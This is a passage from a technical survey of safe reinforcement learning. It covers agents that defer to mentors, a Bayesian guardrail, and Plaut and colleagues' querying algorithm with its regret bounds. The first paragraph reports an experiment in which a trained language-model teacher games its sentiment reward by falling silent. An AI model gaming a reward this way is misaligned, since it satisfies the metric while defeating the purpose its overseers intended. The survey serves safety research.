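Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a student's replies. They allowed the teacher a total divergence of 20 nats from the original model per conversation. The teacher used much of this allowance early on to switch to saying nothing. The student then also replied with silence, which earned a neutral reward of 0.5. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the original model above the trained teacher 89 per cent of the time with the 20-nat allowance and 85 per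 cent of the time with a 10-nat allowance. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple, unhumanlike behaviour with only a small divergence. It does not confirm another premise of the theory, that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they maximize reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose to measure divergence from the pessimistic imitator instead. As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is then within the same divergence of the person. The agent asks for help when it has no acceptable action. They could not test this, because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend one where catastrophes are possible.

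*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar caution to a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if the risk of harm is too high. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, the guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.01, while another has a posterior of 0.1 and predicts it with probability 0.5. The products are 0.009 and 0.05, so the guardrail uses the second theory's estimate of 0.5, whereas the posterior-weighted average is about 0.06. If the true theory has a positive prior, the guardrail's estimate eventually stays at or above the true risk, but the result gives no number of observations after which this is certain.

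### A simpler agent with a rate

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst-case calculation with a wider range of rewards that the agent considers possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. The agent maximizes its Bayesian expected reward. Once it is used to high rewards, it believes that a novel plan could improve its reward only slightly but could reduce it greatly.

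Suppose L is 100 and a familiar plan has a value of 0.9. A new plan would give −100 forever with probability p and 1 forever otherwise. Its value is 1 − 101p, so the agent prefers it only if p is below about one in a thousand. If even the best plan has a value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over for that step. At step t, the agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3), for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.

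For any ε > 0 and any mentor whom the agent selects often enough, the expected number of the first T steps on which the mentor's policy is better than the agent's by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). Ebtekar and Cohen call this sublinear regret, but it compares the agent with the mentor from the history already reached, so lasting damage from earlier steps does not count. As in the earlier work, a separate theorem covers such damage by showing that only a mentor can trigger a sufficiently simple event for the first time. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one does not get worse as the true environment becomes more complex.

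The mentors' share of control falls slowly. With γ = 0.99, the random periods alone put a mentor in charge about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step, and still about 4 per cent around step 10¹². The ideal agent is also incomputable, because its prior covers all computable environments.

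## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations to avoid catastrophe

The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* has only one goal, to avoid irreparable errors. It asks its mentor for help when its situation is too far from those in which it has seen the mentor act, whereas the agents of Kosoy and of Cohen and Hutter compare models of their environment. Plaut and colleagues presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. A more general version of the method appeared in 2026 in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, as part of *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

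### The chance of getting through the whole run

On each step t, the agent observes a state s_t and takes an action a_t. The payoff μ_t(s_t, a_t) is the probability that this action does not cause a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs,

μ₁(s₁, a₁) × μ₂(s₂, a₂) × … × μ_T(s_T, a_T),

is the probability that the agent gets through all T steps. Since each payoff is conditional on the earlier steps, the product is correct even if the risks on different steps are related.

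Small risks at each step reduce the product of the payoffs much more than they reduce the average. A surgical robot with a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe on every step has an average payoff of 0.999, but its chance of completing a million steps without a catastrophe is about e^(−1,000). To have a 97 per cent chance, it needs an average risk per step of about three in a hundred million.

The agent never sees its payoffs. A robot can observe that a patient survived a cut, but not whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a million. It learns only by querying the mentor, who follows a fixed policy π^m and shows the agent which action this policy prescribes. The mentor may be imperfect, so regret measures how much worse the agent does:

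Regret(T) = E[log(product of the mentor's payoffs) − log(product of the agent's payoffs)].

The mentor's payoffs here come from the mentor's actions in the states the agent meets, not in a separate run. If the mentor is perfectly safe, a regret of 0.03 means that the agent avoids catastrophe with probability at least e^(−0.03), or about 97 per cent.

The logarithms make the definition stricter. Suppose the mentor has a one in a thousand chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has one in a billion. The agent is a million times less likely to succeed, but the plain difference is below 0.001. The difference in logarithms is 13.8. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the ICML theorem assumes that the mentor's payoff never falls below some positive number μ₀, and the JMLR version assumes this of every payoff. Plaut and colleagues argue that μ₀ should be close to 1 where the stakes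 are high, and that people should perhaps avoid applications for which no such mentor exists. They also bound an additive regret, the sum of the differences between the mentor's payoffs and the agent's, without assuming a μ₀.

The aim is subconstant regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as the run length T grows. Sublinear regret is not enough here, since total regret that grows as √T would still mean near-certain catastrophe in a long run. Total regret can shrink with T even though an agent cannot undo the risks it has already taken, because each T defines a new problem, as each discount factor does in Kosoy's setting. An agent with a longer run ahead of it can be more careful from the first step.

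### Local generalization

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to states in which it has not asked. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that there is a number L such that, for any two states s and s′ and on every step,

|μ_t(s, π^m(s)) − μ_t(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

Both payoffs on the left are for state s, one for the mentor's action in s and the other for the action the mentor would take in s′. If the two states are close, using the mentor's action from s′ in s adds little risk.

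In their example, if a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. With L = 0.01 per millimetre, ignoring the larger spot raises the risk by at most 0.001 compared with whatever the doctor would have done about it.

The assumption fails if the risk jumps for any spot larger than 3 mm and the agent measures similarity by size alone. Plaut and colleagues reply that spots on either side of such a threshold are not really similar, and that a better encoding of the state would place them far apart. The agent does not need to know this encoding, or L, as long as it can compute how far a state is from the nearest of certain earlier states. This requirement is weaker, but someone must still supply a suitable distance measure. The agent cannot check that measure by experience, because it never sees the payoffs. Experiments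 are needed to determine how well real systems recognize unfamiliar inputs.

Local generalization is closely related to Lipschitz continuity, a common assumption that payoffs change by at most some constant K per unit of distance. Suppose the mentor is optimal and two states, s and s′, are a distance d apart. Any action's payoff differs by at most Kd between the two states, so the best action in s loses at most Kd when taken in s′. The mentor's action in s′ is at least as good there, and taking that action in s lowers its payoff by at most another Kd. It is therefore at most 2Kd worse in s than the best action, so local generalization holds with L = 2K.

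Without this assumption, a single wrong action may be fatal even in a state almost identical to one the agent knows. Plaut and colleagues report that avoiding catastrophe is then impossible, even under the other conditions of their positive theorem.

### Why a perfectly safe mentor is not enough

Local generalization and a good mentor do not suffice on their own. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues construct a world in which the state is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent has two actions. They divide the interval into f equal sections and toss a coin for each one to decide which action is perfectly safe there. The other action has a payoff of

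1 − L × (distance to the nearest boundary between sections).

The wrong action is harmless at the boundaries of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is L/(2f). Its average risk is L/(4f). The mentor always takes the safe action.

This world satisfies local generalization. If the mentor would act differently in another state, that state lies beyond a boundary, so it is at least as far away as the boundary. But the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about any other section.

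With a million steps, 1,000 sections and L = 1, an agent that makes about 100 queries leaves at least 900 sections without a query. It can only guess in those sections and is wrong half the time, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each wrong action has an average risk of 0.00025, so their logarithmic losses add up to about 112. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore less than one in 10⁴⁵.

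The number of sections has to suit the number of queries. If there are fewer sections than queries, the agent may learn the safe action in all of them. If there are as many sections as steps, each wrong action is so slightly risky that the total regret stays near L/8. For an agent that makes Q queries, the proof uses about √(QT) sections. Most of them remain unqueried, and regret grows at least in proportion to

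L × √(T/(Q + 1)).

Here Q is the expected number of queries in the worst case. If Q is sublinear, T/Q grows without limit, and so does regret. Plaut and colleagues conclude that any algorithm either queries its mentor at a linear rate or is nearly guaranteed to cause catastrophe. This is a worst-case result. An agent that does badly on average over all the coin tosses must do badly for at least one pattern of them.

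The agent fails because it has too many unrelated facts to learn, even though nothing in this world reacts to it or changes over time. However, the sections become narrower as T grows, so the theorem does not describe an agent running for longer and longer in one fixed world. In a fixed world with 1,000 sections, an agent that knew the boundaries could ask once in each section and be safe from then on.

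The bound also grows very slowly for agents that ask often. If Q is T^0.9, the bound grows as T^0.05. With L = 1 and the constant of 1/8 from the informal calculation, it reaches 10 after about 10³⁸ steps.

### Which mentors an agent can learn from

A positive result therefore needs some limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's policy. They use two standard measures of how hard such a class is to learn.

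The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of states for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. In the world with f sections it is f, since the safe actions can form any pattern. Now suppose a doctor biopsies every spot above some size and ignores the rest. The class of all such cut-off policies has a VC dimension of only 1, because any single spot can fall on either side of the cut-off, but no cut-off policy biopsies the smaller of two spots and ignores the larger.

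The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner. The adversary chooses each state based on what has happened so far, but its answers must remain consistent with some policy in the class. With 1,000 possible cut-offs, a learner that always predicts what most of the remaining candidates prescribe makes at most nine mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of them.

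If the cut-off can be any number, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, because the adversary can always present a spot between, in size, the largest one the doctor is known to ignore and the smallest one known to need a biopsy. Whatever the learner predicts for that spot, the opposite answer is still possible.

To keep this up, the adversary has to hit an ever narrower gap, which smoothness prevents. States are σ-smooth if, on every step, the probability of any set of states is at most 1/σ times its probability under a fixed baseline distribution. With a uniform baseline and σ = 0.01, the adversary can concentrate on any hundredth of the range, but its chance of hitting a gap one millionth as wide as the range is at most one in 10,000.

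When the mentor answers on every step, standard algorithms make few mistakes in two cases. If the class has Littlestone dimension d, the expected number of mistakes is at most d for any sequence of states. If the class has VC dimension d and the states are σ-smooth, the number is of order d log T + 1/σ. Plaut and colleagues stress that ordinary online learning, which has no risk of catastrophe, is tractable under exactly these conditions.

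### Learning from a random sample of answers

An agent that asks on every step never becomes self-sufficient, so the JMLR paper first converts any learner that needs constant feedback into one that makes about k queries over T steps. On each step, the agent queries with probability k/T, independently of everything else. It passes only the queried steps to the original learner, which treats them as the whole run.

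The queried steps are a fair sample, so the expected number of mistakes in the whole run is T/k times the number on the queried steps. If the original learner makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps, the new one makes at most

(T/k) × R(k).

This requires the learner to propose its action before seeing the answer. R must also be concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, because the actual number of queries is random.

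With a million steps and k = T^(3/4), or about 32,000, the agent asks for help on 3.2 per cent of steps. If the Littlestone dimension is 1, then on average the learner makes at most one mistake on the sample, and therefore at most about 32 in the whole run.

The total is this low because the class contains the mentor's policy. Without that assumption, typical bounds are of order √k for k queried steps, and the same calculation would allow about 5,600 mistakes. But even 32 mistakes can be far too many for a surgeon if each may be fatal.

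### The querying algorithm

The next reduction keeps this learner as a default and adds a check for unfamiliar states. The agent maintains a list of states in which it asked because of this check, together with the mentor's action in each. On every step, it does the following:

1. It observes the state. The default learner proposes an action and decides at random whether it wants to query.
2. The agent looks through its list for states in which the mentor took the proposed action, and finds the nearest one.
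3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, or there is none, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the state and the action to the list.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. If the default learner wanted to query, the agent also asks the mentor, but only to train the learner.

Whether a state counts as familiar depends on the action the agent is about to take in it. Suppose ε is 0.1 mm and the list has two entries. The doctor ignored a 3.00 mm spot and ordered a biopsy for a 3.06 mm spot. The agent now sees a 3.15 mm spot. If the learner proposes a biopsy, the agent orders one, because the entry with that action is only 0.09 mm away. If the learner proposes to ignore the spot, the agent asks the doctor, because the entry with that action is 0.15 mm away.

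In step 4, the agent carries out its own proposal even if the mentor has just disagreed with it. The ICML model avoids this oddity because the mentor's action counts after every query. The JMLR agent could also defer to the mentor after every query without weakening its bounds.

The default learner's guarantee assumes that the environment receives the learner's proposed actions, but here the mentor sometimes overrides them. The algorithm therefore shows the learner a simulated history that contains the learner's proposals instead of the actions taken. The states in this history still depend on the real actions, but the guarantee applies because it holds for any way of choosing states that satisfies the smoothness condition, as this one does.

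### Few mistakes, each with a small risk

In the regret proof, the default learner limits the number of mistakes, meaning steps on which its proposal differs from the mentor's action, and the distance check limits the risk that each mistake adds.

Suppose the proposal is wrong. If the state is unfamiliar, the agent asks and takes the mentor's action, so it loses nothing. If the state is familiar, there is an earlier state within distance ε in which the mentor took the proposed action. By local generalization, this action is at most Lε riskier than what the mentor would do now. If R is the expected number of mistakes, then

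additive regret ≤ L × ε × R.

The bound on the logarithmic regret is LεR/μ₀. If a payoff is at least μ₀ and falls short of the mentor's by at most Lε, the ratio of the mentor's payoff to that payoff is at most 1 + Lε/μ₀, and its logarithm is at most log(1 + Lε/μ₀) ≤ Lε/μ₀.

In one dimension, the JMLR paper sets ε to 1/√T, which is 0.001 for a million steps. With a Littlestone dimension of 1 and constants set to 1, the agent makes about 32 mistakes, each with an added risk of at most 0.001, for a total of about 0.03. Each of these mistakes could be fatal without the distance check, and the agent might lose 0.001 on every step, or 1,000 in total, if it didn't also have a good default learner.

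The agent cannot notice its mistakes, because it never sees payoffs and, on most steps, doesn't see the mentor's action either. It also makes more mistakes in a longer run. With 10¹² steps, the bound on the number of mistakes rises to 1,000, but each adds a risk of at most one in a million, so the bound on the total risk falls to 0.001.

### How many queries the agent needs

The default learner makes about k random queries, and the distance check causes others. Plaut and colleagues point out that these other queries can occur in states within ε of each other, so they don't necessarily cover the whole space quickly. Suppose the learner wrongly proposes to ignore a spot and the doctor orders a biopsy. The list now has a new entry under "biopsy" but none under "ignore". If the learner makes the same proposal for an almost identical spot, the agent has to ask again.

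Each of these repeated queries requires a wrong proposal, so there are at most R of them on average. When the proposal is right, the new entry goes under the proposed action. Entries for the same action must be more than ε apart, because otherwise the later state would have counted as familiar. On an interval of length 1 with ε = 0.001, at most 1,000 entries fit per action.

With two actions and a million steps, the total is about 34,000 queries, or 3.4 per cent of all steps. About 32,000 are random, 32 are due to wrong proposals and 2,000 cover the interval. The share of steps with queries and the regret bound both fall in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of steps. With 10¹² steps, the agent asks on about 0.1 per cent of them. The space need not be bounded in advance, since the covering term depends on the distances between the states that occur. This term is much larger in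 more dimensions.

### How the ICML and JMLR rates compare

The ICML algorithm has the same structure. Its default learner is a version of Hedge, a standard algorithm that weights policies and lowers the weights of those that prove wrong. In one dimension and up to logarithmic factors, the ICML algorithm has regret of order T^(−1/3) with T^(5/6) queries, while the JMLR rates are T^(−1/4) and T^(3/4). For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the ICML rates give regret of 0.01 with 100,000 queries, and the JMLR rates give about 0.03 with 32,000.

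The ICML version therefore seems to get lower regret by making more queries. But the later JMLR proof has an improvement that the exponents don't show. If the default learner queries with probability p, the ICML proof bounds its mistakes in proportion to 1/p², while the JMLR proof bounds them in proportion to 1/p. The table gives the bounds for a million steps, including the logarithmic factor, with L and the Littlestone dimension both set to 1. Its last column applies the JMLR bound to an agent with the ICML version's query rate and distance threshold.

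| | ICML version | JMLR version | JMLR bound, ICML settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance threshold | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Random queries | 100,000 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| Mistakes | 1,480 | 32 | 10 |
| Regret | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

With the same number of random queries, the later analysis gives a regret bound about 150 times lower. Its bound also grows more slowly as the states become more concentrated. For smooth states, the ICML bound contains the factor (d/σ) log T, while the JMLR bound contains d log T + 1/σ. With d = 1, σ = 0.01 and a million steps, these factors are about 1,380 and 114.

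The JMLR proof is also more general, because it works with any default learner that has a suitable mistake bound. A better learner would improve the result without requiring a new safety argument.

### Horizon, computation and open cases

Both algorithms must be given T in advance. Plaut and colleagues suggest a standard remedy: run the algorithm for some number of steps, restart it for twice as many, and so on. This keeps the number of queries sublinear and total regret bounded, but regret can no longer go to zero because the total includes the risks of the early runs. With the one-dimensional JMLR rate and a first run of T₀ steps, the bounds for all the runs add up to about 6.3 × T₀^(−1/4). That is 0.2 if the first run lasts a million steps and 0.006 if it lasts 10¹². A designer can therefore keep the added risk small for an unlimited time by starting with a long, cautious run.

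Computation is a more immediate obstacle. For smooth states, the JMLR paper's concrete algorithm approximates the policy class with a finite set of policies and keeps a weight for each one. This set may need up to (41T)^d policies, where T is the number of steps and d is the VC dimension. With a million steps, that is 41 million policies for d = 1 and about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ for d = 2. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, although known techniques may avoid listing the policies.

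The main theorems cover the case of two actions. With more than two, the agent can run one learner per action, each of which predicts whether the mentor would take that action. The mistakes and queries of all the learners then add up.

It is also an open question whether a finite VC dimension is enough if an adversary can choose the states freely. The ICML paper shows that the agent can succeed for at least some classes with a finite VC dimension and an infinite Littlestone dimension.

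### One guarantee for many kinds of harm

The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour does not depend on them, and a single run satisfies the regret bound for every payoff function that meets the local generalization condition. Suppose one payoff function gives the chance of not severing an artery and another the chance of not damaging a nerve. If both meet the condition with L = 1, the robot in the earlier example has an additive regret of at most about 0.03 on each, without being told which injuries matter. A payoff can also be the probability that the next state belongs to a chosen set, which makes it possible to extend the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.

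## From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can be perfectly safe without achieving anything. A self-driving car that never leaves its garage will not hit anyone, but, as Plaut and colleagues remark, it hardly serves as a vehicle. Most environments allow many safe policies, and some earn far more reward than others. Even so, the querying algorithm for avoiding catastrophe also earns reward without modification.

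The JMLR paper proves this in the third and last of its reductions. It covers every algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe, and it applies to multichain MDPs, the general class that allows traps. Let R(T) be the bound on the algorithm's additive catastrophe regret over T steps, and let Regret(T) be the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, in separate runs from the same starting state. Then

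Regret(T) ≤ (T + 1) × R(T).

If R(T) goes to zero as T grows, the right-hand side grows more slowly than T, so the agent has sublinear regret. With a million steps and a catastrophe regret of 0.03, the agent earns at most about 30,000 less reward than its mentor, or an average of 0.03 less per step.

### Why the parked car does not qualify

The theorem requires R(T) to hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. These functions need not describe catastrophes, and the agent cannot tell which ones do because it never sees its payoffs.

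Suppose the mentor would drive out of the garage at once. The parked car has no regret if the payoff is the probability of not crashing. But if the payoff is the probability that the car is outside the garage on the next step, the mentor's action has a payoff of 1 and staying put has a payoff of 0. The parked car's regret then rises by 1 on every step and reaches T, so the car does not satisfy the guarantee, even though it is safe in the ordinary sense.

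An algorithm that satisfies the definition has to match the mentor's chances of reaching any set of states, good or bad. The first version of the paper, from 2025, concedes that this definition of avoiding catastrophe is debatable. The proof relies only on the definition itself, which the querying algorithm satisfies.

Payoffs of this kind are admissible if local generalization holds for the environment's transition probabilities. For any states s and s′, replacing the mentor's action for s with the mentor's action for s′ may change the probability of moving from s into any given set of states by at most L times the distance between s and s′. For example, if a driver brakes to 40 km/h for one bend, braking to 40 km/h for a nearly identical bend must lead to nearly the same positions as the driver's own action there.

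### Worse places and worse actions

The agent and the mentor may be in quite different states after a few steps, which makes their rewards hard to compare directly. The proof therefore inserts a third quantity, the reward that the mentor's action would earn in the agent's state. Write r(s, a) for the reward of action a in state s, π^m for the mentor's policy, s_t and a_t for the agent's state and action on step t, and s_t^m for the mentor's state in its own run. Regret is then the sum of two parts:

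- state-based regret, E[Σ r(s_t^m, π^m(s_t^m)) − Σ r(s_t, π^m(s_t))];
- action-based regret, E[Σ r(s_t, π^m(s_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t)].

State-based regret measures whether the agent has reached worse states than the mentor, and action-based regret measures whether it acts worse than the mentor would in the states it has reached.

Suppose a car slides off a mountain road after 100 steps of a 1,000-step run, while the mentor would have stayed on the road and earned 1 per step. No action earns anything after the crash, so the mentor could do no better from there. Over the last 900 steps, the action-based regret is therefore zero and the state-based regret is 900. Definitions that measure regret from the state already reached count only the action-based part.

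Action-based regret is easy to bound. The reward function, like a payoff function, assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each state and action. If the reward function satisfies local generalization, the catastrophe guarantee covers it, so action-based regret is at most R(T).

### How far the two runs can drift apart

To bound state-based regret, Plaut and colleagues show that at every step the agent is almost as likely as the mentor to be in any given set of states. Let Δ_t be the maximum, over all sets of states X, of the probability that the mentor is in X on step t minus the probability that the agent is.

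Both runs start in the same state, so Δ₁ = 0. On each later step, the difference has two sources. One is the existing difference in position, which would remain if both followed the mentor's policy from now on. It cannot grow that way, because a function with values between 0 and 1 has averages under the two distributions that differ by at most Δ_t, and the probability of moving into X under the mentor's policy is such a function. The other source is new. In its present state, the agent may take an action that is less likely to lead into X than the mentor's action would be. If α_t is the largest expected shortfall of this kind on step t, then

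Δ_{t+1} ≤ Δ_t + α_t, and therefore Δ_t ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_{t−1}.

The proof uses a payoff function based on sets of states that the agent's action might miss. For each step i before t, let X_i be such a set, and let an action's payoff be the probability that it leads into X_i. From step t on, every payoff is 1. The agent's catastrophe regret under this function equals the sum of its shortfalls for these sets. This regret is at most R(T) for any choice of sets, including the worst one, so Δ_t is at most R(T) on every step.

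The catastrophe guarantee limits the total of the small deviations over the run, so it also limits the distance between the agent's run and the mentor's at any moment. The mentor's action therefore earns at most R(T) less, on average, in the agent's state than in the mentor's. Over T steps, state-based regret is at most T × R(T). Adding the action-based regret, which is at most R(T), gives a total of at most (T + 1) × R(T).

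The assumption about rewards is unnecessary. A reward function may jump abruptly, for instance if a car earns a bonus only when it stops exactly behind a line. One can still bound the loss by counting the steps on which the agent's action differs from the mentor's and assuming each loses the maximum reward of 1. For the querying algorithm with one-dimensional states and a million steps, this adds about 32 to a state-based bound of about 32,000, with constants set to 1, so nearly all of the possible loss comes from the states the agent reaches rather than its actions in them.

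Some environments make the factor of T necessary. The 2025 version describes an MDP in which the agent faces some risk of catastrophe on each of T steps. If it survives them all, it earns 1 per step for the next T steps; otherwise it earns nothing. Its regret is T times the gap between the mentor's probability of survival and its own, so if the mentor always survives and the agent survives 97 per cent of the time, the regret is 0.03T. For regret to be sublinear in this MDP, the gap must shrink to zero as T grows, and sublinear catastrophe regret is not enough to ensure that.

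### Heaven or Hell with a mentor

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret by itself. Suppose a mentor would choose Heaven, and the payoff on the first step is the probability that the next state is Heaven. An algorithm with a catastrophe regret of at most 0.03 must reach Heaven with a probability of at least 97 per cent. The querying algorithm is certain to reach Heaven and has no regret, because its list of familiar states is empty at the start, so it asks the mentor and makes the same choice.

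The 2025 version adds a variant that could be called "Heaven or Hell or Purgatory". A third action keeps the agent in the starting state with a reward of 0. This action is always safe because it avoids Hell and leaves Heaven reachable. An agent that knows this in advance still cannot tell which of the other two actions leads to Heaven, and if it never finds out, it earns 1 less than it would in Heaven on almost every step. Plaut and colleagues use the example to show that knowing a safe policy is not enough to earn reward. An agent that has to match a mentor who goes to Heaven cannot stay in Purgatory, because its regret for the payoff "the next state is Heaven" would rise by 1 on every step.

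If the mentor would stay in Purgatory forever, the agent may stay there too. Its regret is zero, because the theorem compares it only with its mentor.

### The rate, and what each extra dimension costs

Theorem 10 combines all three reductions. Let n be the number of coordinates that describe a state, d the VC dimension of the class of possible mentor policies, σ the smoothness of the states, and W the greatest distance between any two states that the agent meets. The querying algorithm satisfies

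Regret(T) = O(L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)),

Queries(T) = O(T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[Wⁿ])).

If the class has Littlestone dimension d instead, the states need not be smooth and the terms with 1/σ disappear.

Both exponents are below 1 for every n, so regret per step and the share of steps with queries go to zero. But the exponents approach 1 quickly as n grows. The table gives the values for a million steps, ignoring all factors except the power of T. Its last column gives the run length at which the regret bound falls to 0.1 per step.

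| Coordinates (n) | Distance threshold | Regions to cover | Regret, and queries | Steps for 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 320,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.28 | 280,000 | 530,000 | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.87 | 870,000 | 930,000 | 10²⁰² |

The reason is the number of regions the agent must become familiar with. A state counts as familiar if it lies within a distance ε of an earlier one, and a space of width 1 with n coordinates contains on the order of (1/ε)ⁿ regions of that size. With ε = 0.001, that is 1,000 regions in one dimension, a million in two and 10³⁰ in ten. An agent with a million steps cannot visit 10³⁰ regions, so it cannot ask for help in each one.

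The agent therefore has to accept a larger ε. In ten dimensions, the theorem sets ε to 0.28, more than a quarter of the width of the space, so the agent relies on answers the mentor gave in states that may be quite unlike its current one. Each wrong action can then add a risk of 0.28L instead of 0.001L. Higher dimension thus increases regret as well as the number of queries.

Changing the settings helps a little, but the dimension matters far more. In one dimension, the paper's formulas would also allow T^(2/3) random queries with a threshold of T^(−2/3). Regret and queries would then both be of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million steps. In n dimensions, the best balance of this kind has the exponent 2n/(2n + 1), which for ten dimensions gives about 520,000 instead of 530,000.

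The problem also arises without delegation. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for reinforcement learning with continuous states and no mentor. A robot with ten joint angles has n = 10, and a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 1,024. The theorem is informative for such systems only if a much shorter description of the state still satisfies local generalization.

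The reduction covers any algorithm with the catastrophe guarantee, so a better algorithm for a special case gives a better reward bound. The ICML paper's second algorithm handles states on a line, where the mentor's action changes at most K times from one end to the other. For any c between 1/2 and 1, it makes at most (W + 4)T^c queries and has a catastrophe regret of at most 2LK·T^(1−2c). For example, the driver of a car on a straight track of length 1 might accelerate up to some point and brake after it, so that K = 1. With L = 1, c = 2/3 and a million steps, the agent makes at most 50,000 queries, and its catastrophe regret is at most 0.02. By the reduction, it earns at most about 20,000 less than the driver, and none of these figures has hidden constants.

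### Who was first

The 2025 version presented its result as the first no-regret guarantee for general MDPs. It did not count Kosoy's bound or the roll-out bound of Maillard and co-authors as such a guarantee. The roll-out bound can be linear in the worst case.

The final version acknowledges that Kosoy's bound is a no-regret guarantee in the discounted sense and claims novelty for infinite state spaces. This is fairer. Kosoy's agent needs to know its discount factor in advance, but the querying algorithm also needs to know T. In both theorems, regret per step vanishes as the horizon lengthens, not as time passes within a single run, so a reader who rejects one theorem for this reason would have to reject the other.

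The remaining claim is narrower and better supported. Kosoy's theorem covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, whereas Theorem 10 allows infinitely many states and needs no list of environments. The final version also describes Kosoy's bound as linear in the number of states, but that number does not appear in Kosoy's corollary, which depends on the number of hypotheses instead. In the published abstract, Plaut and colleagues say only that theirs "may be the first formal proof" that an agent can earn a lot of reward while needing less and less help in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets.

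### Approaching the optimum or the mentor

The two theorems also make different assumptions about the advisor and give different guarantees. The last two rows of the table omit constants and use a horizon of 10¹² steps.

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's reward approaches | that of the best policy | that of the mentor |
| Advisor | ε-sane | any fixed policy from a known class that is not too complex |
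| States | finitely many | possibly infinitely many, with a distance measure |
| Knowledge of the environment | finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one | none beyond local generalization |
| Rewards | known for every state | may remain hidden |
| Regret | 10⁹ | 10⁹ for n = 1 |
| Delegations | 1,000 | 10⁹ for n = 1 |

Suppose an experienced driver usually takes a slow but safe route that earns 0.6 per step, while the best route earns 1. If the driver takes the best action with at least 5 per cent probability in every state and never enters a trap, Kosoy's agent will eventually earn close to 1 per step. If the driver always takes the slow route, condition (ii) of ε-sanity fails, so Kosoy's theorem does not apply. Plaut and colleagues' agent can still learn to earn close to 0.6, but their theorem does not guarantee that it will find the faster route.

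This is because the third reduction doesn't use rewards, and the querying algorithm learns only from the mentor's actions. An agent that never sees its rewards can't tell that another safe route would be better. For the same reason, the theorem holds even if the mentor is reckless, in which case the agent may follow the mentor into a trap and still have little regret. The two benchmarks coincide only when the mentor is optimal.

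Kosoy's agent needs far fewer delegations because it starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each delegation is likely to eliminate some of them, so the agent soon has little left to ask. The querying algorithm has no such list and must keep sampling the mentor's behaviour at random, with as many random queries in its last million steps as in its first million. Over a horizon of 10¹² steps, it delegates a million times as often as Kosoy's agent.

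### Limits and work in 2026

Plaut and colleagues name several limits of the theorem. The algorithm must compute distances between states perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The algorithm must also observe the whole state. If a surgical robot cannot see internal bleeding, two patients who need opposite treatments may look identical to it, and no distance measure on its observations can separate them. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the mentor must answer whenever asked, though a real mentor may be unavailable or slow to respond.

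They suggest that future agents might learn caution without a mentor, from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. Someone who has had serious food poisoning, for example, may be more careful with food afterwards. Their current model does not include this kind of learning.

The algorithm also needs T to be fixed in advance, which is a more serious restriction for reward than for safety. An agent that restarts the algorithm with ever longer runs keeps its total catastrophe regret bounded, but the regret does not vanish. Multiplying this bounded regret by T + 1 gives only a linear bound on lost reward, for example about 0.2 per step forever if the first run lasts a million steps. A longer first run lowers the bound, but this argument no longer shows that the loss per step goes to zero.

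In February 2026, the monthly online Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars posted a talk on Plaut's paper. Later that year, *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* took a different approach to irreversible environments, replacing the mentor with partial knowledge of the environment. The learner knows the transition graph, meaning which states each action can lead to, but not how likely they are. For instance, a robot might know that it may be unable to climb back up a steep slope, but not how often this happens.

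The method uses the graph to compute Bather's hierarchical decomposition of the state space. The decomposition identifies regions where the learner can stay indefinitely and existing methods can explore safely. The aim is an optimal policy for a finite MDP rather than one that matches a mentor's. In "Heaven or Hell", the graph would show that both actions are irreversible, but an agent with a single attempt would still need someone to tell it which one to take.

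## Safe fallback policies that the agent can run itself

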